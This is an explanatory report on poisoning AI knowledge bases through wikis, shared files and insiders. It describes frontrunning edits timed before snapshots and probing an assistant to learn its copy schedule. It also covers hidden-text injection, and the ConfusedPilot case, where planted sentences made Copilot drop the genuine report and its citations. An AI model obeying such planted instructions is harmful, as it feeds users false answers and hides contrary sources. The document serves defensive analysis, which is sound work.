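Some wikis use software called FlaggedRevs, which lets anyone submit an edit but shows readers the last approved version until a reviewer accepts the change. Edits by trusted users skip this review, and each language edition of Wikipedia decides who is trusted. On the German Wikipedia, an account earns this status automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

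Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions from twelve months before each adopted the system to twelve months after. Because the editions vary widely in size, the researchers expressed each monthly count in standard deviations for that edition, so a change of −1 means a fall as large as the edition's usual month-to-month variation. The table shows the estimated change when the system began.

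| Editors | Reverted edits that readers could see | All edits |
|---|---|---|
| Without accounts | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| First edit with an account | −1.76 | about 0 |
| Returning, with an account | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 |

The large falls in visible bad edits are partly a result of how they were measured, since an edit reverted before publication can't count as visible. The falls do show that reviewers rejected many bad edits. The system did not clearly discourage people from submitting bad edits, so the reviewers' workload remained.

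The evidence on lost contributions is less certain. The paper reports that the drop in edits by people without accounts is not significant after correction for multiple tests, but its reported *p*-value of 0.003 is below its corrected threshold of 0.00625, which would make the drop significant. For the other groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Newcomers were only about 2% less likely to return.

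Reviewing edits before publishing them therefore seems to lose fewer honest contributions than requiring accounts did on Wikia. The two studies covered different communities and used different measures, so the comparison is rough. One possible reason for the difference is that FlaggedRevs lets people finish their edit before making them wait.

Review times differ widely between Wikipedia's language editions. The German edition had 19,994 people with review rights, and half of the edits by users without accounts got a decision within two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers, about an eighth as many, and the median wait was more than 13 days. The number and difficulty of edits may also contribute to the difference. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations of the review system in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time it needed.

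The Russian delay would make review before publication useless for outage notices at the help desk. The delay might be tolerable for rarely edited pages, but only if corrections to dangerous errors were reviewed before other edits. If review took 13 days, a rule that hides documents not checked by a deadline would keep most of them hidden for days.

### An attacker who avoids being noticed

Hill and Shaw, like Tran and colleagues, counted an edit as bad only if someone reverted it. The ACTRIAL researchers relied mainly on deletions and an automatic quality check. These are reasonable measures of vandalism and spam, which readers recognise easily. But the study of Wikia sites would have counted an unnoticed change to a date as a lasting contribution. A restriction could therefore remove three-quarters of the recognised bad edits without affecting an attacker who makes such changes.

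An attacker who wants to change one answer can also behave like an ordinary newcomer. According to *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, people deliberately open about 5,000 accounts a day on the English edition. About a third of these edit within 30 days, and roughly a tenth of that third become autoconfirmed in the same period, which is about 170 accounts a day. An attacker who prepared one more account each day would raise that number by 0.6%, far too little to notice in a daily total.

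Review before publication is a stronger barrier because someone reads the edit, but a reviewer checking for vandalism may approve a false but plausible telephone number. An attacker could also avoid review by earning trusted status, which would take a month at ten edits a day under the German threshold. A contributor who earned that status honestly and later turned malicious would already have it.

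Wiki records such as reverts and deletions can't show how often poisoning succeeds, since successful edits may still be in the articles. A company could measure how often its own wiki's reviewers miss subtle changes by planting harmless errors in test pages and recording how many they catch, and how soon.

### Edits timed just before a copy

Quickly reverting bad edits protects a wiki's readers better than it protects systems that copy the wiki. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack called frontrunning, in which someone edits a page just before a dataset's operator takes a snapshot of it. If the snapshot is taken before a volunteer reverts the edit, the dataset keeps the false version. The paper concerns data for training AI models, and when it appeared its authors knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

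A knowledge base that periodically copies a wiki has the same weakness. Suppose the help desk copies a supplier's wiki every Sunday at 2:00, and volunteers there revert a false telephone number after ten minutes. If an edit lasts for a time *s* and the copies are *T* apart, an edit made at a random moment enters a copy with probability

*s / T*

as long as *s* is shorter than *T*. With ten minutes and one week, that is about 0.1%. An attacker who edits the page at 1:55 succeeds almost every time. The false number then stays in the knowledge base until the next Sunday, about a thousand times as long as it stayed on the wiki.

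Poisoning a training snapshot differs from poisoning a knowledge base in how long the damage lasts and how much text an attacker needs. A false page in a snapshot can affect every model trained on that snapshot, but it competes with everything else in the training data. In a knowledge base, the page may disappear when the site is next copied, but few documents compete with it until then, so an attack can succeed with a single well-timed edit.

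The attacker first has to discover the schedule. For a knowledge base, the assistant's answers may reveal it. The attacker could make several harmless, correct edits to the supplier's wiki at different times, then ask the assistant about each one on Monday. The latest edit reflected in its answers marks the approximate time of the copy. This requires a few ordinary questions and no access to the company's systems.

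*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes two timing defences, one of which is to randomise the order in which the operator copies pages so that an attacker can't predict when a given page will be copied. If the help desk spread its copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted ten minutes would have a 10/1,440, or 0.7%, chance of being copied. An attacker who tried once a week for 100 weeks would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the wiki's volunteers blocked the accounts or protected the page.

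The other defence is to hold new content for a while before including it, and to apply any reverts that trusted moderators make in the meantime. With a one-day hold, the ten-minute edit never enters the knowledge base, whenever it is made. Honest updates arrive a day late, but the company can still remove a false page already in the store immediately by applying trusted moderators' reverts to older content without the hold. It should not accept reverts from everyone, because an attacker could then remove a correct page by undoing it on the wiki.

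If the source wiki reviews edits first, the company also has to copy the approved version. A program that takes the newest version of each page, approved or not, could pick up text that the wiki's readers never saw. A one-day hold only helps if someone notices the error within a day. That may be likely on a busy article, but the supplier's page about a discontinued product might not get another visitor for months.

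## Case reports of insiders and compromised contributors

Wikipedia's thresholds and review queues mainly restrict new contributors, but an insider has already passed them. A help-desk engineer who plants a false account-recovery number has permission to edit the page, needs too few edits to reach a rate limit, and may know the content filter well enough to skip the trials that a probing detector detects.

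*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on insiders in general. It notes that insiders may know the weak points of a company's systems and procedures, and that many of their attacks are harder to detect than outsiders' attacks. In a 2017 survey it cites, respondents suspected insiders in 27% of cyber-crime incidents. That figure covers theft and fraud as well as sabotage, so it is a poor guide to how often anyone poisons a knowledge base.

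### Malicious insiders, stolen accounts and honest staff

When a false number appears under an employee's name, the employee may have planted it or copied it in good faith, or someone else may have used the employee's account. Homoliak and colleagues count all three cases as insider threats, along with former employees and contractors who still have access.

The explanation affects the investigation. If a thief used the account, the owner will probably disown the edits, while a malicious employee will call them a mistake. An honest employee will answer truthfully but won't know where the problem lies, so the company has to trace the copied material instead.

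Honest staff can import text they never saw. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a web page contained a paragraph hidden from human readers. A program extracted all the text for an AI travel assistant, which stored the hidden paragraph as a fact and later recommended the attacker's fake booking service. Forcepoint says that shared documents, support tickets and knowledge-base articles could also carry such text. If a help-desk employee uploads a supplier's PDF with a hidden paragraph, a colleague who checks the PDF on screen will miss it too, and would have to read the extracted text to find it.

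### ConfusedPilot, a demonstration

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested what an employee without special privileges could do to Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that uses a company's shared files to answer questions. In their example, a saleswoman at a fictional clothing company saves a false sales report on the shared drive and gives the sales director access to it. She needs no access to the director's other documents.

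False figures alone did not work, because Copilot presented both the false report and the genuine one, with a link to each, so the director could see that they disagreed. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the false report "trumps all other documents", Copilot left out the genuine report. When they added a request not to cite the document "for privacy reasons", Copilot left out the link as well. When they marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer any questions on the subject.

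Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds with 100 genuine documents on the topic and one malicious document, and after 406 seconds with 500 genuine and 50 malicious documents. After the researchers deleted a false report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and gave a broken link. An insider could therefore plant a document, wait for someone to use it and then remove it, but this works only if the victim asks at the right moment. That is likely for a common question at a busy help desk and much less likely for a director's question about quarterly sales.

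Deleting the false report doesn't always end the attack. If the director pastes Copilot's answer into a memo, Copilot can later retrieve the false figures from that memo, which was written by someone honest and senior.

The paper gives timings but no success rates, and it describes Copilot as it was in 2024. An instruction to ignore other documents stands out in a sales report, so a content filter that looks for commands might catch it. But such a filter would not be enough, because DenialRAG's texts contained no commands and still changed answers in simpler systems.

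In Dark Reading's *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* (2024), Claude Mandy of Symmetry, which was involved in the research, wrote that "any identity with access to save documents" could carry out the attack. The recommended defences were tighter control over uploads, regular integrity audits and separate storage for sensitive data. The researchers said Microsoft had been responsive in developing mitigations.

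### The xz Utils backdoor, an incident in software

The best-documented case of a contributor earning trust in order to abuse it is the attack on xz Utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems. An attacker calling himself Jia Tan became a maintainer and added a backdoor that would have let him run commands on servers through OpenSSH, a standard program for remote login. The attack was real, but it is only an analogy for knowledge-base poisoning because the attacker changed software, not documents. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the dates.

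| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| April to June 2022 | Unknown accounts complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| June 2023 | An account called Hans Jansen supplies code that the backdoor later uses |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and releases version 5.6.0 |
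| 28 March 2024 | A developer finds the backdoor, and Debian, a Linux distribution, restores an older version |

The complaining accounts used email addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. They pressured a single maintainer who had described the project as an unpaid hobby. A rate limit would not have affected them, because they influenced who got write access without needing to submit code.

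*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project) and 307 mailing-list messages, and found only eight malicious commits. Most of the attacker's work was on documentation and translations, which built his reputation without attracting much scrutiny. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) also reports no known malicious content in his first contributions. Przymus and Durieux conclude that it is very difficult to tell such a person from a keen volunteer. The project promoted him, and a company that watched only for unusual behaviour might have done the same.

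The attacker also made the backdoor hard to find for anyone reading the project's files. He hid most of it in binary test files, which reviewers rarely inspect closely, and put the script that activated it only in the release package, which he built himself. A knowledge base has the same weakness if a colleague approves a wiki page but the ingestion software takes in a separate export of it, so the company has to check the text that enters the index.

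In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that he found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He found it 33 days after the release, and Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck. An insider's edit to a help page wouldn't be detected this way, because a false telephone number doesn't slow anything down.

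The compromised versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The clean-up still took a lot of work. GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended both the attacker and the honest maintainer, who got his account back five days later and then had to review almost three years of the attacker's work. Openwall (2024) also relays an alert from two open-source foundations about a failed takeover attempt that same spring, so the xz attack may not be unique.

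### Amazon Q and other ways to gain trusted access

In July 2025, an attacker used a stolen credential to add malicious instructions to the source code of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, an AI assistant for programmers, and the instructions were included in an official release. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the credential was an access token in the automated build system that had broader permissions than it should have had. According to a second AWS bulletin (2025), the attacker could steal the token because the build system automatically ran code changes proposed by outsiders, and that code could read the token from the system's memory.

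SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker told journalists he had submitted his proposal on 13 July, and that the release followed on 17 July. The instructions resembled a "wiper", software that destroys data. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since launch, counting earlier versions.

AWS found the malicious code while investigating outside researchers' report of the weakness in its build system. It revoked the token, removed the code and issued a new version. Its first public bulletin came six days after the release. By both available accounts, the attacker's own mistake prevented the damage. AWS states that a syntax error prevented the code from executing, whereas Wiz's *CodeBreach* maintains that it executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo.

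The help desk's ingestion software could have a similar weakness, because it opens files from strangers and can also write to the index. If a malicious attachment took control of the program that reads it, the attacker could bypass the content filter and write to the index. The company can reduce this risk by reading attachments under an account that can't write to the index and passing only the extracted text to a separate program.

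A small configuration error can also defeat a list of trusted contributors. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes filters meant to accept only certain account numbers. An unanchored pattern matches anywhere in the text, so a rule that trusts account 1234 would also accept account 91234. Wiz's researchers demonstrated the flaw on AWS's own repositories, and nobody is known to have used it to add harmful code.

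In early 2026, the security firm Codewall directed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting company McKinsey. Within two hours, and without a login, the agent had read and write access to the production database, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. The exposed data included 3.68 million document chunks from which Lilli drew its answers. The agent exploited an old type of database flaw, which McKinsey fixed within a day of learning about it. There is no report that anyone altered the documents. Codewall sells this kind of testing, and an independent analyst thought it had overstated its findings. Still, an outsider with that access could have replaced text in the index as easily as an administrator.

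### How thin the record is

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an insider poisoning a company's production knowledge base. In a related attack, memory poisoning, an attacker plants false entries in the information that an AI assistant keeps between conversations. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told IT Pro that researchers were responsible for most demonstrations of memory poisoning and that attackers were not yet using it widely (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

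Experiments can't fill this gap, because they measure whether an attack works once someone attempts it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that a memory attack called MINJA succeeded more than 70% of the time, but that later researchers criticised the idealised test conditions. Security companies also have a commercial reason to stress the threat.

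Few reports don't necessarily mean few attacks. A company may correct a wrong telephone number without asking who changed it, or dismiss an employee without publishing the reason. Suppose that companies discover one poisoning in ten and publicly confirm one in ten of those, so that the public learns of 1% of attacks. Even if no company had confirmed a case, there could have been as many as 300 attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 attacks, the expected number of reports is three, and the chance of no reports is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. If the public learned of 10% of attacks, the limit would be 30. Nobody knows the real rate, so we can't tell from the public record whether these attacks are rare.

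The known cases are also unrepresentative. Freund found the xz backdoor because of its side effects, and the Amazon Q code contained an error. An insider who changes one plausible number may leave neither kind of clue, so a false help page could last much longer than the 33 days in the xz case.

### Requiring a second person

A company that can't rely on the editor's honesty can require someone else to approve the edit. Separation of duties applies this to the whole process, so no one person can write a page, approve it and change the permissions. David Clark and David Wilson made the principle central to their 1987 model of data integrity for businesses. At the help desk, the engineer who maintains the content filter could propose changes to a recovery page, but neither the engineer nor the administrator who assigns approval rights could approve them.

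Requiring a person to approve changes before release would probably have had the most effect on the Amazon Q incident, where malicious code went into a release automatically. A reviewer comparing the new version with the previous one might have noticed the instructions to destroy data. The approval would have to come from an account that the stolen token couldn't control.

For xz Utils, the answer is less clear. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) argues that review by several people, provenance checks and public signing logs would have made the attack much harder. That is plausible for the release package, which one person built. But the honest maintainer reviewed some of the attacker's groundwork. He reworked the Hans Jansen code before it was added, and it may have looked like a harmless speed improvement. The project's records also name him as the committer of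 a change with a subtle typo that disabled a security feature. Cox thinks he probably missed the typo.

An insider can make several attempts to get a false number past a careless reviewer. If the reviewer catches 80% of false numbers, and each edit is an independent trial, an insider who tries five edits has a 67% chance of getting at least one approved. The rejected edits look like ordinary mistakes unless someone counts them.

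Collusion defeats the rule if editors choose their own reviewers. If two of the six security team members are working together and one submits an edit, picking the reviewer at random from the other five gives it to the accomplice only one time in five. In open projects, the editor and reviewer may also be the same person under two names. Participants at *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a meeting on software supply-chain security, stressed the importance of knowing who had helped to develop and provide a piece of software. A company knows this about its employees, but a thief with two stolen accounts can still write an edit with one and approve it with the other.

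Two-person approval is hard to apply to ordinary shared documents like the false sales report in ConfusedPilot. If every employee needed a colleague's approval to save a file, work would slow down and colleagues would approve most files without checking them. A company could instead let people share files freely but limit the assistant to approved sources when it answers questions about sales figures, payments or account recovery.

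### Logs, independent sources and removal of access

A log shows who made a change, as long as the person who made it can't rewrite the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry *n* has a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Changing an old entry alters its hash and every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash. The administrator could also prevent an event from being logged.

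In ConfusedPilot, such a log would have recorded who wrote the deleted report even though Copilot's link no longer worked, but it would not have prevented the false answer. In the xz case, investigators used the extensive public history of the attacker's work in the clean-up, but that history had not alerted anyone beforehand. A log also records the account used, so if the account was stolen, the log points to an innocent employee.

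Checking content against independent sources can reveal an error even when no one suspects the author. The company could check the sales figures in a report against its accounting system, and the recovery number on a wiki page against the telephone provider's records. For xz, someone could have rebuilt the release from the public files and compared the result with the published package. This would have taken skill, because release packages normally contain extra files. After the backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux switched to building xz directly from the project's repository.

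The comparison fails if the same person can change both sources, or if one is a copy of the other. A director's memo based on Copilot's false answer would seem to confirm the false report. A careless reviewer can also defeat the check by assuming the official record is out of date and changing it to match the wiki.

Removing access promptly limits further damage. AWS revoked the stolen token, and GitHub suspended the xz attacker on the day of the discovery. At the help desk, access should end when an employee leaves or a contract expires, and the company has to replace any passwords and tokens the person knew. A colluding colleague can continue the attack from another account, and a manager who forgets to report a departure leaves the old account open. Poisoned pages also stay in the knowledge base after their author loses access, so the company has to withdraw them. If it can't tell which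 pages are false, it has to withdraw all pages from the same source.

### Watching staff

Companies can also monitor employees for signs of misuse. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that, despite the xz attack, nobody had yet tried to automate the detection of similar behaviour in other open-source projects. Because nearly everyone is honest, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a company has 2,000 employees and its monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of them each month, it produces 240 false alarms a year. If two employees a year poison the knowledge base and the system catches one of them, investigators find one culprit among 241 alarms. At three hours per alarm, the search takes more than 700 hours.

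Responding to an alarm can also cause harm. Singh and Sharma (2022), in *A systematic literature review on insider threats*, warn that employees may be unable to use a system when they urgently need it. At the help desk, a suspended engineer wouldn't be able to correct the instructions during an outage. The company could instead hold back the suspicious edit and leave the rest of the engineer's access in place while someone investigates.

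Some of the detection methods that Singh and Sharma list use browser history, email contacts or typing rhythm. Typing rhythm may help expose someone using a stolen account, but none of this information shows whether a telephone number is correct. Collecting it also intrudes on employees' privacy and can reveal protected activity. Homoliak and colleagues classify whistle-blowers as malicious insiders, although they take no side on the ethics. A system trained on such cases could flag an employee for reporting wrongdoing.

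Recording changes to the knowledge base is less intrusive than reading employees' email and provides more relevant evidence. The company needs to know which account changed a recovery number, what the old number was and who approved the new one. But if managers use these records to count mistakes, an employee who fears an investigation may leave a wrong page uncorrected. The company could let only a few investigators see the records and require them to identify a specific suspicious edit before they examine one person's history.
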